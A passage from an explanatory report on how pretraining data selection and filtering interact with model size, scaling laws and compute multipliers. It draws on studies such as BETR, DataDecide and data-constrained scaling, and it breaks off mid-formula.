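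A small model may therefore learn more facts if its training data contains fewer of them. Gu and colleagues randomly removed part of the knowledge-rich text so that the model saw the remaining facts often enough to pass the threshold. They also rewrote facts more compactly to fit more mentions into the same number of tokens. Both methods helped, including on real biographies from Wikipedia.

However, adding more versions of a fact can reduce accuracy. In *Language models struggle with compartmentalization* (2026), a small model trained only on biographies of 15,000 invented people reached 83.8% accuracy on them. When the training text also included the same facts as questions and answers, the model answered nearly all of the questions correctly, but its accuracy on the biographies fell to 18.8%. So relevant text can use up capacity too, if the model stores each version of a fact separately.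 Allen-Zhu and Li saw no such problem when a language model wrote 40 versions of each biography.

### What this would change in a scaling law

Suppose that selection makes k times as much of a model available for the target text, and also makes each token worth q ordinary ones. The scaling law then becomes

L = E + A / (kN)^α + B / (qD)^β.

With k at 2, a 1-billion-parameter model has the same size term as a 2-billion-parameter model trained on unselected text. With the re-estimated constants, that term is 0.28 instead of 0.36. The lower limit on the model's loss also falls by 0.08, so it could match the larger model after 2 trillion tokens. It could not do so if selection changed only the data term.

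Longer training should therefore help tell the two effects apart. If selection only adds effective tokens, the loss gap between same-sized models trained on selected and unselected text should shrink to zero. If k is 2, a gap of 0.08 should remain at 1 billion parameters and 0.03 at 10 billion, although the saving in parameters is a factor of 2 at both sizes. A fair test needs enough fresh text of both kinds, because repetition would make the result harder to interpret.

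If k and q rise by the same factor, the best ratio of tokens to parameters stays about the same, which is consistent with the constant ratio in *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*.

Some theory supports a size term that depends on the text. *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model* (2026) analyzes a very simple model that predicts each word from the one before it. The benefit of making this model wider depends on how uneven the text's word frequencies are, so a filter that makes them more or less uneven could change A or α. Unlike real language models, however, this model cannot adapt its internal representation of words to the text.

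A single k is still a simplification because, in Gu and colleagues' argument, the saving depends on how much selection raises the frequency of the particular thing the model has to learn. The saving may also depend on model size, if larger models have room for the irrelevant text as well.

### Facts in natural text

Measurements on invented people may not carry over to real facts, which differ in frequency and some of which a model can partly guess from others. Ye, Feldman and Talwar tested the idea on Wikipedia in *Cram Less to Fit More* (2026). They argue that a model trained on more facts than it has room for stores fewer than its capacity allows, especially if some facts are much more common than others. Their method uses the training loss to drop some facts and even out the frequency of the rest.

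A 110-million-parameter model trained this way learned 1.3 times as many facts about people, places and other entities as it did with ordinary training. It matched a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on the full text, and *Cram Less to Fit More* reports no harm to general language ability.

That is a multiplier of about 12, much larger than in most comparisons of selected and unselected text. But on the full text, the model with 12 times as many parameters learned only about 1.3 times as many facts. At a fixed number of bits per parameter, it had room for 12 times as many, so it was probably far from full and may have needed more training. The result is good evidence that dropping facts helps a small model, but much of the multiplier comes from how little the larger model gained from its extra parameters.

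Overloading can also waste capacity when the training data is random. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) trained adapters, which are small sets of extra parameters added to a finished model, on random token sequences. The best adapter stored 2.00 bits per parameter. But on several models, adapters given the largest set of sequences showed no detectable memorization of any of them, even partial, by the end of training.

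In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) tested 93 open models that people actually use, ranging from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. The 1,400 questions covered facts of varying obscurity, such as the year a museum opened or the specialty of a little-known researcher. Accuracy rose steadily with the logarithm of model size, which explained 91% of the variation. For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, the total number of parameters predicted accuracy better than the number used per token.

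Newer models were not measurably more accurate than older ones of the same size. Accuracy rose by 0.13 percentage points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The densing law of Xiao and colleagues, under which models of a given size improve rapidly over time, would imply 1.29 points a month. Over two years, accuracy would rise by about 31 points at that rate, compared with about 3 points at the observed rate.

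Training data improved considerably over the period, so this counts against the idea that cleaner text automatically frees up room for facts. Targeted selection could still help, because developers usually filter for educational value or benchmark scores, and a page that gives a museum's opening year may well fail such a filter. The questions were also chosen to cover facts that are hard to infer. Li argues that reasoning and following instructions are different, because better training can fit those skills into fewer parameters.

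### Skills as well as facts

Irrelevant text appears to harm rare skills as well as facts. Gu and colleagues also found a threshold when the rare material was a simple reasoning task, calculating the slope of a line. The harm to skills might still be smaller if they take fewer parameters to store than facts.

Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, trained models of 4 million to 4 billion parameters on up to 210 billion tokens of natural text. They inserted examples of two artificial tasks into the text, comparison and modular addition (addition that wraps around, as on a clock), with randomly chosen tokens in place of numbers. They varied the frequency of these examples from about 1,000 per batch to one every ten batches, and tested the models on pairs they had not seen, so that memorizing the examples would not be enough to solve the tasks.

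Only the larger models learned the rare tasks. In a simplified version of the experiment, every model could learn each task on its own, so a lack of room for the solution doesn't fully explain the small models' failure. Small models seem to forget the rare task between examples. When Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues kept the total number of examples the same but inserted them in larger, less frequent groups, the model learned the task less well.

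To see how ordinary text affected the task, they compared the direction that would move the parameters to improve comparison with the direction in which training on ordinary text was moving them. Unrelated directions have a similarity of zero. The similarity averaged below 0.0001 for the 1-billion-parameter model, with a spread of 0.02, and 0.10 for the 20-million-parameter model, with a spread of 0.09. In the smaller model, ordinary text therefore kept disturbing the parameters the task relied on. Larger models have enough room to learn the common material thoroughly, after which it hardly disturbs the rest.

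The small model has enough capacity for the task, but it can't retain what it learns while so much other text competes for the same parameters, even with very long training. This mechanism lies somewhere between running out of capacity and learning slowly. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues suggest that making a task more frequent in the training data may teach it more efficiently than making the model larger. They did not work out how many parameters a given increase in frequency would replace, and the tasks they inserted are far simpler than most of what people want from a language model.

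Filtering can also remove too much. When Morris and colleagues trained models on real text, the models memorized particular passages until they ran out of capacity. With still more text, they memorized less and learned more general patterns. Having more text than a model can store may therefore help it generalize, and filtering the text down to a small, narrow collection would lose that benefit.

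### A very small world

In *TinyStories*, Eldan and Li (2023) asked whether small models write poorly because English is inherently complex or because their training text covers too many subjects. They had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write short stories using only words that a typical three- or four-year-old would understand. To keep the stories from being too similar, each had to include three words chosen at random from a list of about 1,500.

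Models with fewer than 10 million parameters, trained only on these stories, wrote several paragraphs of fluent and consistent English. Models of around 125 million parameters trained on broad collections of text rarely managed more than a few coherent words. In one example, a girl tastes her friend's soup and makes a face. A 28-million-parameter model continued with the friend apologizing and finding some bread and cheese. GPT2-XL, which is 54 times as large, had the friend scowl and compare the soup to the girl's daughter.

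Even in this small world, larger models seemed to reason better. In another example, a girl likes cats and dogs, but her mother won't get her a dog. A model with 2.5 million parameters had the girl ask her mother again for a dog, while one with 33 million had her ask her father for a cat.

So the size a model needs to write coherent English depends heavily on what it has to write about. That fits the idea that broad text takes up too much of a small model's capacity, but the comparison with GPT2-XL can't confirm it. The stories are simpler than web text as well as narrower, with shorter sentences and more predictable plots. GPT2-XL also had no special training on children's stories, the same problem as in the Enron email comparison. No filter could have selected this training set from an ordinary pool of text, because much larger models wrote it on request.

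## How is the claim tested across model sizes?

The comparison between a 28-million-parameter story model and GPT2-XL changed the text, the training and the model size at once. A controlled test changes only the training set and the number of parameters.

In the design that needs the least compute, researchers train two models of the same size on different datasets. Comparing the models shows which dataset is better and, if the researchers test them at intervals during training, how many fewer tokens a model needs with the better dataset. Because the models are the same size, the comparison can't show whether better data reduces the number of parameters needed.

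Researchers can train models of several sizes on each dataset and look for a small model trained on selected text that matches a larger one trained on baseline text, as Yu and colleagues did with the Enron emails. The comparison covers only the sizes they train.

With enough runs, researchers can fit a curve to each dataset's results and use it to estimate results for model sizes they never trained. Each dataset needs its own curve. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) cites several studies in which a scaling law held only while the composition of the training data stayed the same.

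### What has to stay the same

A fair comparison fixes either the number of training tokens or the training compute, and the choice affects the result, as DatologyAI's figures showed earlier. All the models must also use the same tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. If one tokenizer makes longer tokens than another, a billion of its tokens contain more text, and the losses per token are not comparable.

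The training recipe can matter more than the data. In *open-sci-ref-0.02*, Nezhurina, Raj and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 300 billion tokens of C4 and compared it with a model of the same size that Hugging Face had trained on 350 billion tokens of C4. Their model averaged 54.8% on 11 tasks, and Hugging Face's averaged 50.6%. Training their model on the educational pages of FineWeb-Edu instead of C4 raised its score only to 56.7%. The recipe therefore added about 4 points and the better dataset about 2. Someone comparing published models could easily mistake the effect of the recipe for an effect of the data.

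A badly trained model at one end of a curve also distorts the whole curve. Nezhurina and colleagues point out that scores seem to rise steeply with size when the smallest model in a series was badly trained. A badly trained large model flattens the baseline curve, which makes the equivalent size of a small model look bigger than it is.

### Why training losses are not comparable

Comparing datasets by the loss each model reaches on its own kind of text can be misleading, because some text, such as cookie notices, is easy to predict even though a model learns nothing useful from it.

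*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* shows how large this effect can be. The fitted lower limit on the loss was about 1.69 for unfiltered text from one pool and about 1.29 for the 3% of that pool most similar to a set of benchmarks. By the Chinchilla formula, that gap is around five times the reduction in loss a 1-billion-parameter model would get from doubling in size, but it mostly reflects how predictable the selected text is.

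Testing every model on the same text removes this problem but favors models whose training data resembled that text. Loss on general text also poorly predicts performance on harder tasks. Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, ranked 18 public models by their loss on web text and compared that ranking with the models' ranking on six difficult reasoning benchmarks. The average rank correlation was only 0.36, where 1 would be perfect agreement. These models differed in much more than their training data, but the result helps explain why researchers prefer to compare datasets by benchmark scores.

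### Benchmark-targeted ranking

The largest test of this kind comes from *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*, which appeared in July 2025. Its selection method, benchmark-targeted ranking (BETR), looks for web pages that resemble benchmark questions:

1. Compute embeddings for over 14,000 benchmark examples and for 10 million documents sampled from the pool.
2. For each example, rank the sampled documents by similarity. A document's score is the best rank it achieves for any example.
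3. Train a fastText classifier to tell the top 10% of these documents from the rest.
4. Run the classifier over the whole pool, and keep the highest-scoring documents until they contain 10% of the pool's tokens.

A document therefore has to resemble one question closely rather than many questions moderately. Rewarding average similarity instead lowered a 7-billion-parameter model's score from 62.2% to 58.2%. The researchers also tried the simpler approach that Yu and colleagues had used for email, a classifier trained to distinguish target text from web text. The classifier was 99.5% accurate, but the text it selected gave a score of only 59.7%. As with the emails, the two kinds of text were so easy to tell apart that high accuracy was little evidence that the classifier was useful.

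BETR mainly targeted ten common benchmarks, using only their training questions. Targeting the test questions instead made almost no difference (62.4% against 62.3%), so the gains don't depend on access to the test questions.

The researchers applied BETR and other filters to two pools of text. DCLM-RefinedWeb is a lightly filtered web collection of 24 trillion tokens. Nemotron-CC has 6.3 trillion tokens, of which 1.9 trillion are web text that a model rephrased. Each combination of pool and filter counted as a dataset, for a total of 11. The researchers trained 53 models on each dataset, or over 500 in all. The models had between 50 million and 6.6 billion parameters and were trained on 1.1 to 152 billion tokens.

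They then fitted curves in two stages. The first stage predicts how well a model can predict the correct answers to a benchmark. It uses the Chinchilla formula, with the loss L measured in bits per byte of text, which doesn't depend on the tokenizer. The second stage converts this loss to accuracy with an S-shaped curve:

accuracy = c₂ + c₁ / (1 + e^(−k(L − L₀))).

The constant k is negative, so accuracy is near c₂ when the loss is high and rises toward c₁ + c₂ as the loss falls. The researchers fitted both stages separately for every dataset and benchmark, because the same loss can go with different accuracies on different datasets. This makes sense, since a model's accuracy also depends on the probability it assigns to the wrong answers.

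### How much compute BETR saves

The curves show the accuracy of a model with the best balance of parameters and tokens for each training budget. The researchers calculated compute multipliers from these curves, averaging over the range of accuracies that two datasets share.

BETR's average multiplier was 4.7 on each pool relative to unfiltered text. Relative to the DataComp-LM filter, it was 1.8 on DCLM-RefinedWeb and 2.5 on Nemotron-CC. It was 2.8 relative to Nemotron-CC's own high-quality selection. The multiplier varies widely across benchmarks. In the table, every multiplier is relative to unfiltered text from the same pool, and the last column is for a version of BETR that targeted 39 benchmarks not listed there.

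| Benchmark | DCLM-RefinedWeb | Nemotron-CC | Nemotron-CC, other benchmarks targeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 17.9 | 10.4 | 6.1 |
| PIQA (everyday physical tasks) | 9.7 | 9.5 | 0.4 |
| MMLU (academic knowledge) | 5.7 | 5.2 | 6.6 |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 3.6 | 4.5 | 3.3 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 3.0 | 3.6 | 4.4 |
| HellaSwag (everyday scenes) | 3.1 | 2.7 | 0.6 |
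| WebQuestions (factual questions) | 1.3 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| WinoGrande (what a pronoun refers to) | 1.9 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Average over all ten | 4.7 | 4.7 | 3.0 |

The researchers suggest that selection works best when the relevant information is concentrated in particular documents. Pages about school science are easy to pick out, whereas almost any well-written page gives some practice with pronouns. This explanation fits TriviaQA and WebQuestions less well, since they test facts but selection improves scores on them only a little. Perhaps the facts they test are scattered over too many pages.

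The last column is a better guide for a general-purpose model, because its developer can't know every task in advance. Its average multiplier is still 3.0, but a multiplier below 1 means that selection did harm. This happened on PIQA, where the selected text needed about two and a half times as much compute as unfiltered text to reach the same score.

### From compute to parameters

If the best model size grows as the square root of compute, a multiplier of 4.7 means about 2.2 times fewer parameters and 2.2 times fewer tokens. When BETR targets other benchmarks, the same conversion gives a factor of about 1.7.

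A weakness of this conversion is that it assumes both datasets have the same best ratio of tokens to parameters. The steady ratio described earlier supports this assumption, but the researchers determined that ratio from each dataset's own loss, and the best ratio for a particular benchmark can differ.

The square root also compares a small model with a larger one that trained on more tokens. The published constants for the two curves allow a direct estimate of equivalent size, with the number of tokens held fixed. Take a model with 790 million parameters trained on 152 billion tokens that BETR selected from Nemotron-CC. The constants for ARC-Easy give a loss of

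0.514 + 0.185 + 0.029 = 0.728,

where the second number comes from the model's size and the third from its training tokens. The second-stage curve converts this to an accuracy of 76.3%. To reach 76.3%, a model trained on unfiltered text needs a loss of 0.724, because its second-stage curve is slightly different. Its lower limit is 0.376, and its data term at 152 billion tokens is 0.088. That leaves 0.260 for the size term, which corresponds to 4.2 billion parameters. The table repeats the calculation for shorter training.

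| Tokens for each model | Accuracy of the 790-million model, selected text | Equivalent size on unfiltered text | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38 billion | 74.3% | 6.4 billion | 8.1 |
| 76 billion | 75.5% | 5.1 billion | 6.4 |
| 152 billion | 76.3% | 4.2 billion | 5.3 |

All these multipliers are well above √10.4, or 3.2, the square-root estimate for ARC-Easy. When the number of tokens is fixed, only extra parameters can make up for the worse text, so the model needs more of them. The multiplier falls with longer training because the model trained on unfiltered text gradually makes up for the text's lower quality. Small models in commercial use typically train on trillions of tokens, so their multiplier may be even lower.

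If compute is held fixed instead, there is no equivalent size. A larger model then has to train on fewer tokens, and the best model of any size trained on unfiltered data would score only about 72%.

These estimates are rough because an error of one point of accuracy in one of the curves could change the 4.2 billion to 3.3 or 5.5 billion. ARC-Easy is also among the benchmarks that gain most from selection, so an average over many tasks would give a smaller multiplier.

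### How much text to keep

A small model and a large one may not want the same filter. The researchers also trained models on the top 3%, 10% and 30% of Nemotron-CC by BETR score, and on all of it. At 10²⁰ operations, the top 3% was best. At around 10²² it was the top 10%, and the curves predict that the top 30% will be best at 10²³. They summarize the trend as

best share (in %) = 4 × 10⁻⁵ × C^0.25,

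where C is the training compute. On DCLM-RefinedWeb the exponent was only 0.14, and the predicted best share at 10²³ operations was 10%. The grid stopped at 6 × 10²¹ operations, so both figures for 10²³ are extrapolations. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, discussed earlier, found no clear trend in the best share to keep, so the rule may depend on the filter.

If the trend is real, comparing model sizes using the same filter can be misleading, because a strict filter favors the small model and a developer training a large model would choose a looser one. The next section covers whether completely unfiltered text wins at very high compute.

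The trend is weaker when a model of fixed size trains for longer, which is the usual way to get a good small model. At 6.6 billion parameters, training on ten times as many tokens multiplied the best share by only about 1.35. Strict selection therefore remains useful, but it may not leave enough text. The top 10% of Nemotron-CC contains 630 billion tokens and the top 3% only about 190 billion, so training on trillions of tokens would mean repeating the same text many times. BETR's scaling curves are based on the assumption that fresh text is unlimited.

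### What the chosen benchmarks leave out

BETR can also target a single benchmark. The researchers trained a specialist model for each of the ten benchmarks, each with 7 billion parameters and 140 billion training tokens. Every specialist came first or tied for first on its own benchmark. The MMLU specialist scored 53.0% on MMLU, while the model trained on unfiltered text scored 27.4%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. A model of the same size needed ten times as many unfiltered tokens to reach 54.6%.

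Models specialized for one benchmark often did badly on others. The WinoGrande specialist scored 21.7% on TriviaQA, compared with 33.7% for a model trained on unfiltered text. The model trained to target all ten benchmarks together avoided most of these losses and ranked between first and fourth on every one.

Even ten benchmarks are a narrow target, though. The table shows average scores for 7-billion-parameter models trained on 1.4 trillion tokens from DCLM-RefinedWeb.

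| Training text | Ten main benchmarks | 39 other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 63.3% | 44.2% |
| DataComp-LM filter | 64.8% | 46.3% |
| BETR, targeting the 39 others | 65.0% | 46.4% |
| BETR, targeting the main ten | 66.5% | 44.2% |

The model that scored best on the ten targeted benchmarks did no better on the other 39 than a model trained on unfiltered text. Its score on symbolic problem solving was lower, at 20.8% compared with 22.5%. On Nemotron-CC, the same version of BETR beat unfiltered text by 3.5 points on the 39 benchmarks but lost to the DataComp-LM filter. So the multiplier of 4.7, and any reduction in parameter count derived from it, applies to the ten targeted benchmarks and may not apply to others.

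### Direct comparisons with larger models

DataComp-LM made this kind of controlled test common in 2024. Li and colleagues set up five scales, from 412 million parameters trained on 8.2 billion tokens to 6.9 billion parameters trained on 276 billion tokens, and fixed the training recipe at each one so that entrants could change only the data. The team also ran 416 experiments to find a good training set.

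They then trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 2.6 trillion tokens, mostly of the resulting text, and compared it with Meta's Llama 3 8B. Their model scored 63.7% on MMLU and 57.1 on their 22 core tasks, while Llama 3 scored 66.2% and 57.6. Their model took 6.6 times less compute to train, mostly because it used less data. Llama 3 was trained on about 5.8 times as many tokens but had only 1.1 times as many parameters. Because the models are so close in size, theirs would cost almost as much to run. The comparison also isn't controlled, because the two models had different designs and recipes, and Meta has not published Llama 3's training data.

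DatologyAI has compared different sizes directly, though it was testing its own product, which included synthetic text. Its 1.3-billion-parameter model scored 56.5%, slightly beating a 2.7-billion-parameter model trained on the same number of DCLM tokens. That gives it an equivalent size just above 2.7 billion parameters and a multiplier slightly over 2. The gap was much larger against RedPajama, the collection the company had started from, on which the 2.7-billion-parameter model scored 52.0% after training on 180 billion tokens.

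The small model scored 53.1% after training on only 60 billion curated tokens. It beat the larger RedPajama model with about half the parameters, a third of the tokens and a sixth of the compute. A model of the same small size trained on 600 billion RedPajama tokens still scored about 2 points lower, so longer training does not easily replace curation. But the company tested only two sizes, so it is unclear how far above 2.7 billion parameters a RedPajama model would have to be to match the small curated one.

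### Do small runs predict large ones?

Training models of several sizes on every candidate dataset is expensive, so developers usually train only small models on each one and assume that the best dataset for them will also be best for the final model. This assumption is less risky for someone who wants a small model, because the test models can be close to the final size. But testing whether better data can replace a larger model also requires a baseline curve showing how larger models perform, and estimates of that curve from small models may be wrong.

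Early results were encouraging. When Li and colleagues compared ten ways of preparing data, scores at 6.9 billion parameters had a correlation of 0.84 with scores at 412 million and 0.98 with scores at 2.8 billion.

Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025), in *DataDecide*, tested the practice more thoroughly. They trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, on each of 25 datasets, with three random starting points, for 1,050 models in all. They measured how often results from small models correctly predicted which of two datasets would produce the better 1-billion-parameter model. Results from 150-million-parameter models, which take about 2% of the larger model's compute, were right for around 80% of the 300 possible pairs. Some of the errors must involve datasets that are nearly tied, since repeated runs of the same 1-billion-parameter model could differ by as much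 as 2 points.

None of the eight methods that Magnusson and colleagues tried for fitting curves to several small model sizes beat a simple ranking at one size for the same compute. This is somewhat surprising, because a curve, unlike a ranking at one size, can predict that one dataset will overtake another. The curves often crossed, but the researchers could not easily tell real crossings from noise. The experiment is also less useful for estimating equivalent size because every model had 100 training tokens per parameter. Larger models therefore saw more text, and a smaller model that matched a larger one would have used both fewer parameters and fewer tokens.

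Accuracy doesn't distinguish well between very small models, because many of them score close to chance. On several benchmarks, Magnusson and colleagues got better predictions by using the probability a model gives to the correct answer instead. On MMLU, ARC and HellaSwag, this method picked the right dataset over 80% of the time with 0.01% of the final model's compute. Patel and colleagues ran small models over solutions written by experts and recorded measures such as how highly each model ranked the expert's next token. On the same 25 datasets, this matched the quality of ordinary benchmark tests with roughly 10,000 times less compute.

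In *Small-to-Large Generalization*, Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) also found that small models can be informative even when they perform poorly. They trained models on ten datasets and compared losses on six tests. Losses at 57 million parameters generally correlated well with losses at 760 million, although the smaller models used 175 times less compute. This was true even on some tasks where the smaller models' accuracy was no better than chance. At 40 million parameters and 370 times less compute, the correlation weakened for two sets of factual questions, SQuAD and TriviaQA. Small models were less dependable for choosing individual documents. When Khaddaj and colleagues used them to select training text for the 760-million-parameter model, the benefit began to decline once the small model used four times less compute than the large one, though the selected text still worked better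 than randomly chosen text.

In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) raise a more serious objection to the fixed recipe, arguing that using the same settings for every dataset only looks fair. A company tunes the settings of its final model to the data it has chosen, so the best dataset is the one that does best after tuning. They trained a 125-million-parameter model on DCLM and on a version with more duplicates removed. Which dataset did better depended on the learning rate, with DCLM ahead at one rate and behind at a slightly higher one, and a developer might reasonably choose either rate.

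They then ranked 23 datasets with small models and compared the rankings with those from larger models, of up to 1 billion parameters, tuned separately for each dataset. At standard learning rates, the rank correlation was below 0.75. Tuning every small run would take a lot of compute, so they propose training the small models at a rate 10 to 100 times lower than usual, which raised the correlation above 0.92. With very small steps, the change in test loss depends mainly on whether the training text pushes the parameters in the same direction as the test text would, while larger steps add effects that depend on the exact rate. The low-rate method therefore largely measures how similar the two texts are, so the choice of test text matters a great deal.

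The objection also applies to BETR and DataComp-LM. BETR used one learning rate for all its scaling runs, with a scheme meant to make that rate suitable for every model size, but did not tune it for each dataset. If selected and unfiltered text have different best rates, some of the measured advantage of selected text could come from the learning rate. However, Li and colleagues found that improvements in data were largely independent of the training settings, so the effect, which matters most when datasets are close in quality, may be small when one is much better than another.

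Some rankings change with model size even when the recipe is sound. Nezhurina and colleagues trained models of four sizes on nine datasets, and the datasets' ranking was mostly stable. The exception was MixtureVitae, which contains a lot of mathematics, code and instructions, some of it synthetic. It ranked near the bottom at 130 million parameters, so researchers testing only at that size would have rejected it, but it was about level with FineWeb-Edu at 1.7 billion. Most of its late gains came from MMLU and one other test where familiarity with instructions helps. On the remaining nine tasks, FineWeb-Edu still led by 64% to 59%.

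Rankings can reverse over much smaller differences in size. In *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026), a 35-million-parameter model had a lower loss after 36 passes through a Wikipedia-based training set than after 24. At 80 million parameters, 24 passes gave a clearly lower loss, by 0.139. Only a run at the larger size could reveal this reversal. More precise measurements at the smaller size would not have helped, because the effect of each repetition count changed with model size.

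## Does the benefit of selection disappear as models grow?

A filter that helps a small model can be useless or even harmful for a large one. Tests of BETR suggested that filters should be looser when training budgets are larger. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) argue that with enough compute, it is best not to filter. If so, the number of parameters that selection saves depends on model size, and a saving measured on small models may not carry over to large ones.

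### Raw and filtered text with plenty of compute

Researchers who study selection usually fix the amount of training and assume that good text won't run out. Mohri and colleagues instead fixed the amount of text and looked for the lowest loss that a model of any size, trained for any length of time, could reach with a given sample of Common Crawl. Their smallest sample had about 670 million tokens, and they made five filtered versions of it.

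| Filter | Share kept | Tokens left |
|---|---|---|
| Pages with at least two common English words, such as "the" | 50.4% | 340 million |
| Pages without much internal repetition | 45.3% | 300 million |
| English pages | 28.2% | 190 million |
| RefinedWeb (all of the above and similar rules) | 13% | 87 million |
| DCLM-Baseline (RefinedWeb, then removal of duplicates and the fastText quality filter) | 2.1% | 14 million |

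Long training runs repeated the same text many times. To limit memorization, the researchers tuned weight decay, a setting that keeps a model's parameters small. They measured loss on C4, FineWeb-Edu and Cosmopedia, a collection of synthetic texts. All three are much cleaner than raw web pages, so the tests should have favored models trained on the filtered text.

Raw text gave the worst results at small compute budgets and the best at large ones. With enough training, models of 330 million parameters or more reached a lower loss when trained on the raw sample than on any filtered version. The lowest loss in this experiment, 3.37, came from a 1-billion-parameter model trained on raw text. The smallest model, with 15 million parameters, still had a higher loss with raw text than with four of the five filtered sets after up to 100 billion tokens, or about 150 passes through the raw sample.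 There was no sign in its loss curve that this would change.

The comparison with DCLM-Baseline is not very informative, because 14 million tokens are far too few for a model with a billion parameters. Mohri and colleagues therefore repeated it with 100 million tokens of DCLM-Baseline. Raw text still gave better results when the model was large enough and trained for long enough.

They also varied the sample size, up to 10 billion tokens, and the model size, up to 7 billion parameters. In these experiments, they compared raw text only with RefinedWeb. The table shows how long a 1-billion-parameter model had to train on raw text to beat its best result from training on RefinedWeb for any length of time.

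| Raw sample | Passes needed | Training tokens | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 670 million tokens | about 1 | 0.7 billion | 4 × 10¹⁸ |
| 2 billion tokens | about 3 | 6 billion | 4 × 10¹⁹ |
| 10 billion tokens | about 10 | 100 billion | 6 × 10²⁰ |

A sample 15 times as large therefore needed about 150 times as much training. Larger models needed fewer passes. With 80 million parameters, raw text eventually beat RefinedWeb on the smallest sample, but no amount of training would have let it do so on the 10-billion-token sample. Loss can start to rise again after about 100 passes, so if a model needs that many, raw text may never overtake RefinedWeb.

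### Adding junk on purpose

To see how much bad text a model can tolerate, Mohri and colleagues added two kinds of junk to the 670-million-token sample. One was random sequences of 10,000 made-up words, such as "bwdws" and "xkk", and the other was additional web pages with their words shuffled.

Both kinds hurt the 15-million-parameter model, and the harm shrank as models grew. After about 11 billion training tokens, the 330-million-parameter model had a lower loss with shuffled pages than without them, except when they outnumbered the intact text eight to one. That run was still improving when it ended.

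Shuffled pages still show which words tend to occur together. For example, a scrambled sentence about the capital of France contains both "France" and "Paris". The shuffled pages were also new to the model, while the alternative was to repeat the same intact pages. So the experiment shows only that scrambled new text can help a model more than another pass through familiar text, not that junk is good for a model.

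This tolerance seems to conflict with the experiments on invented biographies, in which junk greatly reduced the number of facts a model stored. But much of that harm disappeared with longer training, and a model could lose many obscure facts without much change in its average loss over ordinary text.

Some kinds of bad text should hurt a model of any size. If the training data often gives Copenhagen as the capital of France, the model will learn the wrong answer. Mohri and colleagues searched Common Crawl for pages related to MMLU questions and had GPT-5 mini judge whether each page supported or contradicted the correct answer. In the four subjects they report, supporting pages outnumbered contradicting ones by at least ten to one. In astronomy, the averages were 2.03 supporting pages and 0.14 contradicting ones. This was a brief check on subjects with distinctive keywords, so it doesn't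 rule out topics on which the web is mostly wrong.

### A model with room for both

Mohri and colleagues explain the effect of model size with a very simple model, which multiplies each input by a matrix to predict an output. The rank of the matrix, r, is the number of independent patterns it can represent, so it plays the part of model size. The data comes from several tasks, each with a single pattern to learn, and the inputs make it clear which task an example belongs to. The lowest possible average error is then

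noise + σ²ᵣ₊₁ + σ²ᵣ₊₂ + … ,

where σ²₁, σ²₂ and so on measure how much each pattern contributes to the outputs, in descending order. A pattern counts for more if its task is common or if it has a strong effect. In other words, the best model of rank r learns the r most important patterns and misses the rest.

Suppose 30% of the examples are useful text and 70% are junk, and the two patterns are equally strong and unrelated. Their values of σ² are then 0.3 and 0.7. A rank-1 model minimizes its error by learning the junk pattern, which leaves an error of 0.3, all on the useful text. If a filter removes the junk, the same model learns the useful pattern perfectly. A rank-2 model learns both patterns, so the filter makes no difference.

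The example resembles the measured difference between the 15-million-parameter model and the larger ones. It also fits the idea that selection frees up part of a small model's capacity, and implies that this benefit vanishes once a model has enough capacity to learn everything. However, the proposition assumes unlimited data. It can explain why junk text does little harm to a large model, but not why the model ends up better with raw text than with filtered text, which depends on how much text the filter leaves.

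### The cost of rereading

RefinedWeb keeps 13% of the raw text, so a model that trains on it for the same number of tokens has to read each page almost eight times as often. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* measures what repeated text is worth, using more than 400 models with up to 9 billion parameters. If U is the number of distinct tokens and R is the number of repetitions after the first pass, the text is worth

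D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

fresh tokens, where R* is about 15. Four passes are worth 3.7 fresh ones, so a few repetitions cost almost nothing. An 8.7-billion-parameter model that made four passes through 44 billion tokens ended with a loss only 0.5% higher than one trained on 178 billion distinct tokens. Sixteen passes are worth about 10.5 fresh ones, and no number of passes is worth more than 16.

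This limit is a serious problem for strict filters. Suppose a filter keeps a tenth of a pool, and each token it keeps is worth four ordinary ones. No matter how long training runs, the filtered text can't be worth more than 0.1 × 4 × 16, or 6.4 times the pool's tokens, while the raw pool can reach 16 times. By this formula, raw text overtakes filtered text after about 7.6 passes through the pool, when a model trained on the same number of filtered tokens has read its text 76 times. A filter that keeps a share s of the pool eventually does worse than no filter unless each token it keeps is worth more than 1/s ordinary ones. That threshold is about 8 for RefinedWeb and 48 for DCLM-Baseline. This calculation treats quality as a multiplier on tokens, so it leaves out any capacity that filtering frees up in a small model.

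The same work has a matching formula for parameters, in which a model that is too large for its supply of distinct text gains less and less from extra parameters. A strict filter shrinks that supply, so it also reduces the benefit of using a large model.

In *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering*, Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024) had already found such a reversal in CLIP models, which learn to match images with captions. They took 128 million pairs from the web and applied a popular filter that keeps about 10%. When they trained on 128 million pairs, counting repeats, the filter raised average accuracy on 18 tasks by 7.5 percentage points. Beyond about 450 million, training on the unfiltered pool gave better results. By then, training had used each filtered pair more than 30 times, compared with three or four times for each pair in the full pool.

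Their account of this differs slightly from the formula above. They assume that error falls as a power of the number of examples, nᵇ, where b is negative and a more negative b means more useful data. Each repetition moves b closer to zero:

b after k repetitions = b × (1/2)^(k/τ),

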